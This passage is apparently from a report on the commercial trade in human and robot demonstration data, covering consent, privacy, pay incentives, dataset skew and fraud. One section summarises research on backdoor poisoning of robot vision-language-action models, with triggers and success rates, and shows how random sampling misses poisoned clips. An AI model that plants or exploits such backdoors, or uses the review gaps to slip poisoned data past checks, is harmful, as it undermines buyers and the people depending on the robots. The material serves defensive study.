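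A withdrawal of consent is also hard to honor fully once a model has been trained on the video. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, and the only sure way to remove a video's influence is to retrain the model without it. A month of one person's shifts would be about 1 percent of EgoScale's 20,854 hours, so the developer would have to repeat an expensive training run to produce a robot that behaves almost the same.

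The law may still require action if someone could extract personal data from the model. The European Data Protection Board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of that is insignificant. A model that outputs only movements reveals little about the kitchens where people were filmed. World-action models such as GR00T 2 need closer checking, because the images they predict could in principle reproduce a room from the training data.

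Early withdrawal avoids most of these problems. A data company could hold new footage for 30 days before delivering it, so that people have time to withdraw consent before anyone trains on it.

### What blurring and hashing leave behind

Blurring faces seems to have very little effect on how well robots perform. Song and colleagues trained one model on their original video and another on the same video with faces blurred, then gave each 20 attempts at six tasks. The results for each task differed by at most one attempt, probably because the robot relied on people's posture and arm movements.

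Hughes and colleagues tested their face-detection software on 1,336 faces. At the setting used for the release, it found 77 percent of all faces but only 51 percent of the smallest. A standard detector found 25 percent. The software then follows each face from frame to frame and covers some that it missed at first, so the final result should be better. A more sensitive setting would have found 88 percent, but with four times as many false alarms, which often blur the hands or objects that developers want to see. The team chose the less sensitive setting to keep the data useful, which gave bystanders less protection.

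Hub Labs cuts footage instead of blurring it, but its software checks only one frame every two to six seconds. A visitor's face that is visible for one second has a 50 percent chance of falling between checks if they are two seconds apart, and an 83 percent chance if they are six seconds apart.

Removing sound is simpler and more reliable. HABIT and RoboCap-10k never record it, and HubEgo-100K removes it before release. EgoTools records sound with the video, so overheard conversations need a separate check.

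Names are also easy to remove, but the codes that replace them can still link a person's recordings. Palanisamy and colleagues use a salted hash, a code computed from the contributor's identity and a secret value. Outsiders can't easily reverse it, but anyone with the secret value and a list of the 25 contributors could work out whose code is whose. The code also links all of a contributor's footage, about 22 hours on average. HubEgo-100K's codes do the same, and they appear alongside the date and time of day. A neighbour who recognises a kitchen in one clip could therefore find everything else the contributor recorded.

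Footage of a kitchen can be enough to identify a household. Someone could compare it with photos in an old property listing, or work out the street from the view through a window. Ego-OSCAR's paired cameras also capture depth at distances of about half a metre to four metres, so software could reconstruct parts of a room to scale, including the doors and windows. A cot, a wheelchair or a shelf of religious books reveals more about the people who live there, and the GDPR gives special protection to information about health and religion. Developers pay for variety between homes, which includes the details that make each home recognisable, so blurring them all would remove much of what the robot is supposed to learn.

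### Who would pay for stricter consent

Stricter consent rules could hurt the people who most need the money. Buyers might avoid the cost of translators, explanations and withdrawal systems by recruiting only in rich countries or filming in their own studios. An extra 10 yuan an hour is a good offer for a sewing worker who is doing the work anyway, and she would be poorer if a rule ended it.

Explaining the project properly wouldn't cost much, however. HubEgo-100K's contributors recorded an average of about 50 minutes each. Paying similar contributors 20 yuan an hour to listen to a ten-minute explanation would add about 4 yuan to the cost of each hour of footage, or at most 4 percent of the usual Chinese selling price. In a factory where people record for weeks, the extra cost per hour would be close to zero. A withdrawal system costs more because the company has to keep records of who made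 each file, but buyers who want proof of a recording's origin also need those records.

Employers can improve consent without lowering pay. The bonus gives a sewing worker an option she didn't have before, and taking it away wouldn't make her freer. Kirubakaran's problem was that she got an instruction with no explanation. Telling workers what the camera is for and letting them refuse takes nothing from those who want to take part. People with one skill and few savings also have the most to lose if the footage helps to automate their work, so they have particular reason to want to know its purpose.

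The objection is more convincing for bystanders. A family living in one room can't easily film someone cooking without filming everyone else, while a family with a separate kitchen can close the door. If a platform rejects every clip that shows another face and pays only for accepted footage, crowded households earn less and may disappear from the data. Blurring those faces instead, and asking each adult in the home for consent once, would keep more of these households in the data. Visitors would still appear without having agreed, unless the collector stopped filming.

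## How payment rules decide what gets recorded

A platform that rejects clips showing other people's faces will tend to end up with little footage from crowded homes. Other rules about pay and acceptance also affect which tasks, places and mistakes a dataset includes. These rules are likely to matter most when collectors choose what to film and are paid only for footage that passes review, because they then earn the most from tasks that are easy to set up, repeat and keep in view.

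Suppose a collector records for 90 percent of the time spent folding laundry, and the platform accepts 90 percent of the footage. Repairing a tap involves finding tools and shutting off the water, so the collector records for only half the time, and the platform accepts 60 percent of the footage because the sink often hides the hands. An hour of effort then produces 0.81 accepted hours of laundry or 0.30 of tap repair. At 20 yuan per accepted hour, the collector earns about 16 yuan for an hour of effort on laundry and 6 yuan for an hour on tap repair. The platform would have to pay 54 yuan per accepted hour of tap repair for the two jobs to pay the same for an hour of effort.

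Those percentages are only an illustration, and no published experiment seems to have varied collectors' pay and tracked what they filmed. Better evidence supports other links between rules and data.

| Rule | Likely effect on the dataset | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per accepted hour | More easy, repeatable tasks | Inferred from the incentive |
| Both hands must be in view | Less sweeping and one-handed work | Measured differences between tasks |
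| Failed takes don't count | Fewer mistakes and recoveries | Documented rule; small experiments on the cost to robots |
| Collectors follow a fixed task list | Few rare events | Published lists; the loss of rare events is inferred |
| Companies recruit where labour is cheap | Many hours from a few countries | Published country shares; the role of wages is inferred |

An ordinary quality check, such as the rule about hands, can favour some jobs over others. In *HubEgo-100K*, both hands appear in 91 percent of sampled frames when people peel or shell food, but in only 52 percent when they sweep or vacuum. A platform that sets a high minimum for visible hands will therefore reject more footage of sweeping than of peeling or shelling, even when the collector sweeps well. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their checks leave one-handed work, fast movement and poor lighting underrepresented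 in RoboCap-10k.

Buyers have good reason for such checks. *Ego Guidance* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers added video from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday footage. The model performed worse with the raw video than with robot data alone. When the team kept only steady clips with a visible hand, about a quarter of the original 3,976 hours, the video helped. The differences were only one or two percentage points, but the discarded footage would have cost a buyer money and made the robot slightly worse.

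### Repeating set actions in a mock room

At the humanoid-robot training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district, collectors work in 16 full-scale mock settings that cover factories, smart homes, elderly care and 5G applications. According to Beijing Government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025), the robots had learned more than 20 basic skills and succeeded over 95 percent of the time at tasks such as sorting materials and packaging products. The centre produces more than 6 million "data points" a year, a unit that the announcement doesn't define. The centre's general manager, Zhu Kai, told reporters that even one basic skill requires thousands of sets of data (The Standard, August 2026).

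Other centres also depend on repetition. One in Hubei province spent 200 million yuan on mock kitchens and bedrooms. Its programme manager, Zhang Jia, said collectors have to repeat an action hundreds to tens of thousands of times (Emirates 24|7's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race*). A project leader at another company gave the same range in eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks*. Workers at a Shanghai startup open and close a microwave door hundreds of times, according to SiliconANGLE.

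The Shandong site with a daily quota of accepted time has 33 collectors, 31 robots and 28 stations. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* reports that collectors there repeat a single sequence more than a thousand times in one scenario. The quota gives them a reason to prefer repetition, because a practised sequence yields accepted time steadily, while a new one leads to more failed takes. But managers choose the tasks, and they may want the repetition for technical reasons.

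Staged rooms let a robot record its own joint positions without getting in a worker's way, and they let staff change one object at a time, as AgiBot's do at the mock drinks shop. Staff can also create events that seldom happen in a real shop, such as a cup tipping over at the till, but only if someone has thought of the event and put it on the list.

Shijingshan's 95 percent success rate on listed tasks is weak evidence of how well its robots would do other work. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared 12 models for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, and all of them did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. The model that did best on unfamiliar tasks succeeded in 25.2 percent of attempts at them, compared with 80.2 percent at tasks it had trained on. Another model beat a rival on familiar tasks but did worse than it on unfamiliar ones.

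### Filming people at their normal jobs

HubEgo-100K and RoboCap-10k instead record people doing their own work. Hub Labs asks each contributor to film a named task with a phone on their head, using their own tools and materials, but doesn't script the work. For RoboCap-10k, employees of partner firms wear a 250-gram hat with six cameras during paid shifts of 6 to 12 hours, and don't stage or repeat anything for the cameras.

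| | *HubEgo-100K*, first release | RoboCap-10k (Hughes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 10,124 | 10,000 |
| People | 12,227, with a median of 21 minutes each | Number not given |
| Places | 15,548 environments, with 83 percent of hours in workplace settings | Workplaces in 11 countries |
| Tasks | 56 task types in 30 work categories | 2,000 tasks in 200 types and 18 families |
| Largest group | Building sites and renovation, 12 percent of hours | Machine sewing, 15 percent of hours |
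| Hard tasks | 34.5 percent of hours | 470 of the 2,000 tasks |
| Median clip | 4.9 minutes | 17.8 seconds |

An "environment" in HubEgo-100K is one contributor's setting of one type, such as their kitchen or workshop. A workshop where two colleagues film counts as two environments, so there are somewhat fewer separate places than environments. The "workplace" share also includes trades practised in homes, which make up 27 percent of all hours.

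No contributor supplied more than 22.3 hours, or 0.22 percent of the total. Hub Labs uses an "effective number" to measure how evenly the hours are spread.

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is each contributor's share of the hours. The result is 5,666, which means the hours are spread about as evenly as if 5,666 people had recorded the same amount each. The same calculation for the 56 task types gives 31.

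Some of that evenness exists because Hub Labs rebalanced the hours after collection so that no task type would dominate. Eleven task types now have between 317 and 323 hours each, and another 14 have between 68 and 70. Pet-grooming salons have 318 hours and farm and grounds crews have 319, which is unlikely to reflect how much footage of each came in. Hub Labs hasn't released the footage it removed, so outsiders can't tell which tasks contributors filmed most when they were paid to record.

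The finished dataset still gives some evidence that paid collectors don't mostly film easy tasks. Software classed only about 18 percent of the hours as easy, and making beds, sweeping floors, taking out rubbish and feeding pets account for 11 hours in total. This is probably because Hub Labs asked people with a trade to film it. When a company recruits collectors for particular jobs, recruitment may affect what gets recorded more than the hourly rate does.

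Workers in RoboCap-10k have almost no choice of task, since they record shifts they would have worked anyway. The dataset's skew must therefore come mainly from which firms joined and what the editors kept. Machine sewing, harvesting and farm work, food cutting, and manual crafts and assembly make up 45 percent of the hours. Construction makes up 1.3 percent, and household work is largely absent. The 500 most common of the 2,000 tasks account for 53 percent of the hours.

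Even when recording is unscripted, interruptions may be edited out before the footage reaches the buyer. Hughes and colleagues cut out idle time and walks between work points, and every RoboCap-10k clip has to show one recognisable task. Hub Labs keeps only segments in which the hands are doing the named task. If a plumber stops fitting a valve to mop up a leak, the mopping may be cut, although a household robot would need to know what to do about the leak.

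### From college towns to low-wage workplaces

Older egocentric datasets have a different skew. Zamani and Ziaeetabar point out that EPIC-KITCHENS covers kitchens in four Western cities. Ego4D has 3,670 hours of video from nine countries, but its camera wearers were concentrated in cities and college towns, and the pandemic pushed filming toward activities at home. The written descriptions in such datasets are overwhelmingly in English, and Ego4D's reflect the word choices of annotators at two sites. These patterns are consistent with university researchers recruiting people who live nearby.

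Later datasets can inherit the bias. *EgoFun3D* (2026) collects 517 videos of people operating household objects, and taps and stoves make up most of the data because so much of the footage comes from kitchens. The collection covers 32 categories of object, but its videos from one existing dataset cover only five, and those from another cover only eight. Its developers filmed 259 videos to fill the gaps, and those are more balanced. A developer can correct a skew this way, but only after noticing it and paying for new recordings.

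Commercial collection has moved away from Western kitchens. India and the Philippines account for about two thirds of RoboCap-10k's hours, while six of the other nine countries contribute less than 1 percent each. Low wages are a plausible reason, since collectors in India and China earn much less than Americans who do similar work. But Hughes and colleagues don't publish pay by country. They also recruited through local partners, so the country shares may also depend on which partners found willing employers. HubEgo-100K doesn't help settle this because Hub Labs removed location data to protect contributors.

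This newer skew could help a robot meant to sew in a factory, but it is less useful for one that will load dishwashers, because recordings from garment factories don't show that task. Zamani and Ziaeetabar warn that models trained mainly on Western kitchens may do worse in other cultures and kinds of work. Models trained on a collection dominated by workplaces in two Asian countries may likewise do worse in Western homes.

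### Whether to buy more places or more repetitions

What gets recorded matters mainly because robots learn less from the thousandth recording in one room than from the first recording in a new one. The most direct test is a set of 2025 experiments by Lin and colleagues, reviewed in *HubEgo-100K*. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. With one object per place, the score for pouring water in unfamiliar settings rose from 0.14 with training data from one place to 0.74 with data from 16. Extra demonstrations stopped helping after about 50 per place.

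Lin and colleagues reached about 90 percent success with new places and objects after 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, or 1,600 in all. At that rate, the thousand repetitions in one Shandong scenario could have covered 20 places. However, each place in the study also had a new object, so the variety of places alone doesn't explain the result. A factory that wants a robot to do one job at one station may still have good reason to buy the thousand repetitions.

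*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on AgiBot World. Three versions of a model were each pretrained on a tenth of the dataset, chosen in a different way, and then given the same further training on four tasks, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich. The version pretrained on only a few settings scored 0.33 out of 1, the version pretrained on the few tasks most relevant to the test scored 0.36, and the version pretrained on a sample of every task scored 0.46. The broad sample did better than the relevant tasks even though fewer of its recordings showed the skills the robot needed (59 percent, compared with 71 percent). A buyer who orders only recordings that resemble the target task may therefore get less for the money than one who buys a broad mix.

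The right kind of variety depends on what will change for the robot. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robots practised on eight tasks that varied either the scene or the object. Varying the scene improved results in new scenes by 6.6 percentage points, and varying the object improved results with new objects by 9.4 points.

*EgoVerse* (Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of places from that of people in human video. One laboratory recorded two tasks, placing a cup on a saucer and folding clothes, with fixed groups of 16 people and 16 scenes. More scenes helped most with new places, especially when there was little data overall, while more people helped the model with demonstrators it hadn't seen. But adding human video reliably improved robots only when the training also included human and robot recordings of the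 same tasks in similar settings. A varied video collection may therefore be a poor purchase for a developer with no matching robot data.

*What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 hours of natural cooking video with 145 hours recorded at tables in a laboratory. Robots trained on the cooking video succeeded in 41.5 percent of attempts across six tasks, against 19.4 percent for the laboratory video and 12.0 percent for robot data alone. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that varied scenes matter more than volume. But they used several cameras to work out the hand positions in the cooking videos, and when software estimated those positions from the head camera alone, success fell to 24.7 percent. Much of the advantage may therefore come from better labels, which staged recording makes easier to produce.

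*Ego Guidance* is the clearest evidence against paying extra for variety. It held the amount of human video at 200,000 clips and varied the range of scenes, objects or interactions. None of these gave a consistent gain, and the widest range of objects did worse. Increasing the video from zero to 1,500 hours, however, steadily improved the robot's performance in unfamiliar simulated conditions. The model learned to predict future images from the video and received no hand positions, which may be why its results differ from those of experiments with recorded movements. A developer buying raw video for pretraining may still do better to pay for volume than for variety.

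Most of these experiments put familiar tasks in new surroundings. Evidence on entirely new tasks is thinner, but it also favours variety. *HubEgo-100K* cites BC-Z, a project whose robot trained on more than 100 tasks and succeeded in 44 percent of attempts at 24 tasks it had never seen demonstrated. It also cites RT-1, where removing a quarter of the tasks took out only 3 percent of the recordings but hurt generalisation as much as removing about half the data. The missing tasks were worth far more than their share of the hours, so a seller paid by the hour would have had little reason to supply them.

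### What disappears with the failed takes

Staged sites and crowdsourcing platforms both discard takes that go wrong. This is sensible for plain imitation learning, because a model copies the mistakes it trains on, such as dropping a cup. But the same rule can also discard the recovery, in which the operator turns the cup upright and finishes the job. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) explains that perfect demonstrations rarely contain situations in which a robot has to recover. Ye and colleagues find that most robot datasets favour successful demonstrations by experts, and that developers often discard failures and near-failures or label them only roughly.

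In *RoboFailAtlas*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how much a robot learns from recordings of recoveries. They trained a robot arm to stack blocks and to put a block in a basket, then let it make mistakes. One version of the model received extra successful demonstrations from ordinary starting positions. Another received the same amount of data in which an operator took over after the robot had missed a grasp, dropped a block or placed it badly. The version trained on corrections averaged roughly 86 percent success, compared with 79 percent for the version given ordinary demonstrations. Each version made only 100 attempts, so the gap is seven successes and could be due to chance. The result does agree with the clothes-folding experiments that Ye and colleagues review.

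Developers can also use failures to decide which successful recordings to buy. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues identified the actions that most often went wrong and selected demonstrations of those actions. Average success on five tasks rose from 38.0 to 46.2 percent, while the same amount of randomly chosen data raised it only to 39.6 percent. The method helped on four tasks and did worse than random selection on the fifth. A developer without a record of its robot's failures couldn't make such a selection.

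Some developers also train on failures. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025) is a VLA that learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections. A second model estimates whether each action went better or worse than expected, and the VLA receives that estimate as a label, so it can learn from a bad attempt without copying it. In *Learning from Failure* (2026), software that generated corrections for failed attempts mostly produced usable ones when the robot had come close to succeeding. A collector who deletes a near miss may therefore be losing more useful data than one who deletes a hopeless attempt.

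Developers can get some failure data without buying it. Zhao and colleagues collected 85,969 failures by running an existing model in two simulators, so no collector had to make mistakes. Working robots also log their own failures. These sources may be better than a vendor's failed takes, because the most relevant mistakes are those the buyer's own robot makes.

Human recording can be much faster than teleoperation for collecting recoveries. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), people deliberately set up a failure, such as an object in the wrong place, and filmed themselves fixing it. They produced more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour as operators who steered a robot. The robot still needed a few recoveries recorded on its own body, but after training on both kinds it did better from failed starting points than after training on robot recoveries alone. A buyer could therefore keep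 the rule about accepted takes and add "recover from a dropped cup" to the task list, so that a recording of the recovery would pass review.

### Whether higher prices would correct the skew

Economists would expect some of these gaps to close without new rules. If every seller offers recordings of laundry and almost nobody offers plumbing, buyers should bid up the price of plumbing recordings until more plumbers wear cameras. Data companies report such demand, and HUMXN's offer to pay for homeowners' plumbing and electrical work is close to a premium for scarce recordings. HubEgo-100K shows that a company can get thousands of people to film skilled trades, but its first release has only 14 hours of recycling and waste sorting and 11 hours of solar, fibre and telecoms installation.

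The pay schemes that companies have made public, however, mostly give extra money for volume. Mifeng's bonus, for example, depends on how much footage is accepted and not on what it shows, so laundry earns the same bonus as a tap repair. The Standard reports a single rate of around 20 yuan an hour for work that includes tightening screws, picking fruit and folding clothes. Even Mifeng's top rate of 45 yuan is less than the 54 yuan that would make the tap repair in the earlier example worthwhile.

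There is equally little evidence of premiums for other scarce data. Shift welcomes difficult cleaning environments but doesn't advertise higher pay for filming them. Beijing's list of wanted datasets includes touch data, which neither HubEgo-100K nor RoboCap-10k contains, but no public price list shows whether an hour with touch sells for more than an hour without it. Private contracts may include premiums, but the data company or a labour agency could keep the extra money instead of paying collectors more for harder work.

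Hourly pay is a particularly poor way to buy variety. Fifty demonstrations at AgiBot's average clip length take about nine minutes, so a collector who records that many in a new home earns 3 yuan at Mifeng's basic rate. Finding the next home could easily take longer than filming in it. A buyer could instead pay a fixed fee for each new home. At fifty demonstrations per home, a 20 yuan fee would come to about 135 yuan per hour of footage. Data recorded without a robot sells in China for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, so the fee alone would exceed prices at the lower end of that range. Such a fee makes sense only for buyers who gain more from new places than from extra hours.

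Prices can correct a shortage more easily when a buyer can describe what is missing. A contract can specify plumbing, a cluttered kitchen, a force sensor or a recovery from a dropped cup, but not events that nobody has foreseen. To capture those, a developer would have to pay for whole working days, including the idle time and interruptions that editors now remove, and search the footage afterwards. A bonus for unusual events would be cheaper, but it would also give collectors a reason to stage them.

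## Careless, faked and poisoned data

A collector who tips over a cup on purpose to earn a bonus has cheated a little, but the recording may still teach a robot something. Buyers lose more when an operator takes a needlessly long route to the cup in every take, or when a contractor fills an order with copies of old footage. In data poisoning, by contrast, someone adds corrupted examples to the training data to change what the model does, for example by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present.

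The Chinese trade sometimes uses "poisoning" more loosely. In *机器人，吃不了“粗粮”*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, 彭海斌 (2026) likens repetitive, low-quality data to poisoning a robot, although nobody in the article intends harm. Buyers need to distinguish careless work from deliberate poisoning, because careless workers leave faults that a reviewer can find, while a poisoner tries to make a recording look normal.

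| Problem | Who gains | What it costs them | What makes it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work | Collectors and contractors, who save time | Pay for rejected or returned footage | Untrained collectors several contractors away from the buyer |
| Fraud for pay | Collectors, contractors and resellers | A second phone, and a customer if they are caught | Many subcontractors, and buyers who can't compare their files |
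| Poisoning | Possibly a rival, an extortionist or a hostile state | A few recordings, plus a way to present the cue later | Open uploads, and reviewers who see only a sample |

### Successful recordings that teach bad habits

For *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the data company Mifeng trained the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on demonstrations that completed the task but had particular faults. When operators took detours, the robot reproduced about 90 percent of the extra distance. With detours in 80 percent of the demonstrations, it worked 29 percent more slowly.

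In another test, a robot had to choose which arm to use to reach a block outside its cameras' view. Some operators could see the block directly and reached for it without searching, so their recordings didn't show why they chose that arm. A robot trained on those recordings picked the correct arm half the time, no better than chance. Other operators saw only what the robot saw and had to look for the block first. A robot trained on their recordings chose correctly every time.

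Collectors don't cause all of these faults. If the video feed lags behind the robot, operators overshoot and correct themselves, and the correction ends up in the data. Robots whose joint sensors start from slightly different zero points can record the same numbers for different postures. In Mifeng's tests, a model trained on recordings from such robots succeeded in 66.7 percent of attempts if some of the data matched the robot it ran on, and in 26.7 percent if none did. Operators also improve with practice. Over five to seven weeks, six operators raised their output from between about 180 and 400 successful items an hour to between 790 and 1,030, so a contractor that keeps replacing its staff will sell mostly beginners' work.

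Recordings can also be well made and still useless to the buyer. 彭's *机器人低质数据泛滥* (November 2026) repeats a trade story that one company bought a million hours and could use only 10 to 20 percent. Mifeng's head, Yao Maoqing, said this really happened. At that rate, footage bought for 100 yuan an hour costs 500 to 1,000 yuan per usable hour, as much as teleoperated data. Yao blames repetition and sellers who record first and find out later what customers need. Mifeng competes with those sellers, but the claim fits what other buyers have said about identical demonstrations from different suppliers.

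### Paid twice for the same hour

The most detailed account of fraud comes from a dealer, given the pseudonym Lao Tai, who has about a thousand collectors in small Chinese towns. 黄思韵 (2026) interviewed the dealer for *数采商眼里的具身智能*, an article in the business magazine Caijing. Some collectors make two recordings at once by placing a second camera beside the customer's device or strapping two phones together with a rubber band. They deliver one recording to the customer who ordered it and sell the other to someone else. Contractors copy memory cards before delivery. Other sellers pass off blurry video from free overseas datasets as their own.

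Long chains of subcontractors make this more tempting. An hour of data that sells for 120 yuan may pass through five or six middlemen, with the village collector who recorded it getting 5 yuan. At that rate, a collector can double their pay by recording for a second client, and has little reason to redo a spoiled take for the first.

Falling prices strengthen the incentive to copy footage instead of recording it. Lao Tai pays shops at least 30 to 35 yuan an hour to film, but says that plain single-camera footage now sells for only 15 to 20 yuan. This is far less than the 100 to 300 yuan that 易 found for data recorded without a robot, probably because that range includes better equipment and processing. Some sellers ask as little as 3 yuan. At these prices, sellers lose money on every hour they record, but not on footage they copy. Honest sellers will tend to stop selling plain footage or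 move to labelled and stereo video, which Lao Tai says can still sell for 150 to 200 yuan.

Resold footage can still be good training data. A buyer that never asked for exclusive rights may get the recording it wanted at a low price. Resale hurts the first buyer, if it paid for exclusivity, and the people on camera, who may never have agreed to the second sale. Duplicates within a single order are worse for the buyer, who pays several times for the same information.

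Some deals involve no data. Lao Tai describes a contract worth several million yuan in which one side bought hardware and the other bought data, but neither delivered anything. Both companies could report revenue, which helps a robot maker preparing to go public. Announced sales may therefore overstate demand, and a company that buys data only to record a sale has no reason to check it. These claims come from one anonymous dealer who took part, so they are better evidence of how such deals work than of how common they are.

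### Backdoors from a handful of demonstrations

Poisoning experiments on robots have so far used small datasets. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) recorded 400 demonstrations of a small arm placing a toy brick on a square and used 320 of them to train SmolVLA, an open model for inexpensive robots. Adding three poisoned demonstrations was enough to plant a backdoor triggered by a cue in the written instruction. With the cue, the robot failed in all 90 attempts and settled into a fixed position. Without it, the robot succeeded about half the time, as it had before the poisoning, so an ordinary test would have missed the backdoor.

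A single poisoned demonstration cut the success rate to 6.7 percent when the instruction contained the cue. Part of that drop came from the cue being unfamiliar, since a model trained only on clean data succeeded just 27.8 percent of the time with the same cue.

Bühler and Schutera were concerned about LeRobot, a platform where hobbyists and laboratories share recordings, but they didn't poison or test any community dataset. They calculated that 1 percent of LeRobot's 22,900 shared demonstrations would be about 230. The attacker they describe needs only to contribute data and later get the cue into an instruction the robot receives.

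In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also assumed an attacker who can alter the data but knows nothing about the buyer's model. They poisoned 10 percent of the 100 recordings for each of five tasks, then tested five kinds of model on a real arm. The cue was a slight change in the arm's starting position, so the attacker also needs access to the robot later, for instance as a maintenance technician. With the cue, the robots failed in 89.5 to 98.3 percent of attempts, depending on the task and model. Without it, poisoning lowered the success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points.

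The results in simulation were less consistent. On long tasks, the backdoor had no visible effect on two of the models, which failed with the cue no more often than clean models failed without it.

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a harder attack, making the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. In one simulated test, they replaced five of 500 demonstrations with poisoned ones. The robot then completed the attacker's task in 86.4 percent of attempts when the cue was in view. Without the cue, it completed its normal task in 95.2 percent, compared with a published figure of 97.6 percent for the unpoisoned model. On a real arm, they used two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones. With the cue in view, the robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 attempts and failed at its own in 72. Without it, the robot succeeded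 at its normal task 60 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent after clean training.

This attacker controls the training as well as the data, but a company that only sells recordings doesn't control the training. Huang and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that are closer to what a seller could do, because they mix poisoned demonstrations into fairly ordinary training. Across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, these methods got the robot to complete the attacker's task in only 13 and 15.5 percent of attempts, but they made it fail at its own task in about 80 percent. A malicious seller could therefore probably make a robot fail much more easily than control what it does.

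### Whether the results apply to pretraining

All three groups trained on hundreds of demonstrations, and the risk may be different for a developer who pretrains on hundreds of thousands of hours. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, a larger collection takes more work. One percent of the human video behind GR00T 2 would be about 4,000 hours, which is a lot to get past a buyer unnoticed. But a larger collection offers no protection if the attacker needs only a fixed number of examples.

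Language models seem to follow the second pattern. Bühler and Schutera cite work by Souly and colleagues in which 250 poisoned samples were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a range that includes most VLAs. At AgiBot's average clip length, 250 clips last only 45 minutes. But a text sample isn't equivalent to a robot clip, and we don't yet know whether robot models behave the same way.

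Other differences favour the developer. Egocentric video contains no robot commands for an attacker to falsify, and the buyer's own software often estimates the hand movements. Developers later train the model on data from their own robots, which may weaken an earlier attack, but in Huang and colleagues' simulated test, 5,000 further training steps on clean data reduced the attacker's success rate only from 86.4 to 73.4 percent. A cue that works on one arm at one table may also fail with other robots, rooms and instructions, which these experiments hardly tested.

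Small post-training datasets look like an easier target. If a developer adapts a general model with five demonstrations of a task, one bad demonstration is a fifth of the set. But the developer's staff can record a set that small themselves or watch all of it.

In these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data themselves. The Caijing and Yicai articles describe copying, resale and useless footage in the commercial trade, but neither reports a confirmed case of a seller planting a backdoor. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that the trade is safe, because a working backdoor leaves the robot behaving normally until someone triggers it, and a company that found one might not announce it.

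### What a random check of 100 clips misses

Most of Lao Tai's trade works without advance payment. The seller delivers a sample or a whole batch, and the buyer checks some of it before deciding whether to pay. Suppose that a share $p$ of the clips is bad, that a reviewer recognises a bad clip with probability $s$, and that the reviewer watches $n$ clips drawn at random from a large batch. The chance of missing every bad clip is

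$$P = (1 - p\,s)^n$$

If 1 percent of the clips are bad and the reviewer recognises every bad clip they see, a random check of 100 clips will find no bad ones with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. That probability is much higher if bad clips are rarer or better disguised.

| Bad clips | Chance of recognising one | Chance that 100 clips reveal nothing | Clips to watch for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
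|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 250 in a million | 100% | 98% | about 12,000 |
| 250 in a million | 10% | 99.8% | about 120,000 |

At 10.7 seconds a clip, 299 clips take less than an hour to watch, and 120,000 take about 360 hours. After those 360 hours, the reviewer has probably found only one or a few of the 250. That may be enough to deal with fraud, since one clear fake justifies sending back the batch, but a buyer worried about a backdoor has to find the rest.

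Contracts that allow some faulty data also leave room for poisoned data. Huang and colleagues poisoned 1 percent of the demonstrations, which is within the fault limit for one of the datasets Beijing wants. A reviewer who found one of the poisoned demonstrations might mistake it for a permitted error.

Buyers can't watch all the footage in the largest orders. Yao told 彭 that leading customers want 50,000 to 100,000 hours a week, and watching the larger amount once would take 2,500 people working 40-hour weeks. Buyers can still improve their checks by sampling every contributor. A hundred random clips from *HubEgo-100K* would come from at most 100 of its 12,227 contributors, while ten seconds from each contributor would take only 34 hours to watch. Sampling everyone would quickly expose a contributor who submits only copies or staged footage, but not one who hides a single poisoned clip among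 many good ones.

### Defences and who would pay for them

Device signatures let a buyer check which camera made a file. *Conceptual Design of an Ecosystem for Real Farm Data Collection* (Tanaka and Sato, 2026) proposes a marketplace, not yet built, in which each recording device signs every file with a secret key held in a tamper-resistant chip. The platform would reject altered files and files from unregistered devices. This should stop people from uploading old downloads or generated video directly. But a genuine device will also sign footage of a staged scene or a screen, and the signature doesn't cover labels added later.

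Sellers have their own reasons to pay for secure devices. Lao Tai developed a headset that uploads encrypted video straight to the cloud so that contractors can't copy it from a memory card, though they could still wear a second camera. A platform could pass the cost of protecting the seller's data on to collectors, the lowest-paid people in the trade, through the rent they pay.

Identity checks and work histories give collectors more to lose if they are caught cheating. A platform can delay payment to new collectors, review more of their footage and close the accounts of cheats, as Tanaka and Sato propose. These checks don't catch a patient attacker who first builds up a good record, or anyone who rents another person's account. They also fail if the buyer knows only the last contractor in a chain of six. The platform would pay for the checks, and honest newcomers would wait longer for their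 wages.

Payment rules can undo this work. Tanaka and Sato would divide part of the revenue equally among everyone who uploads at least one recording in a given period. Equal shares remove a reason to stage rare events, because nobody earns more for filming them, but they reward people for opening extra accounts. If 99 farmers each upload from one account and another farmer uploads from ten, the farmer with ten accounts collects 10 of 109 shares, or about 9 percent of the shared revenue. Each account would need its own registered device, so the price of a device would limit the fraud.

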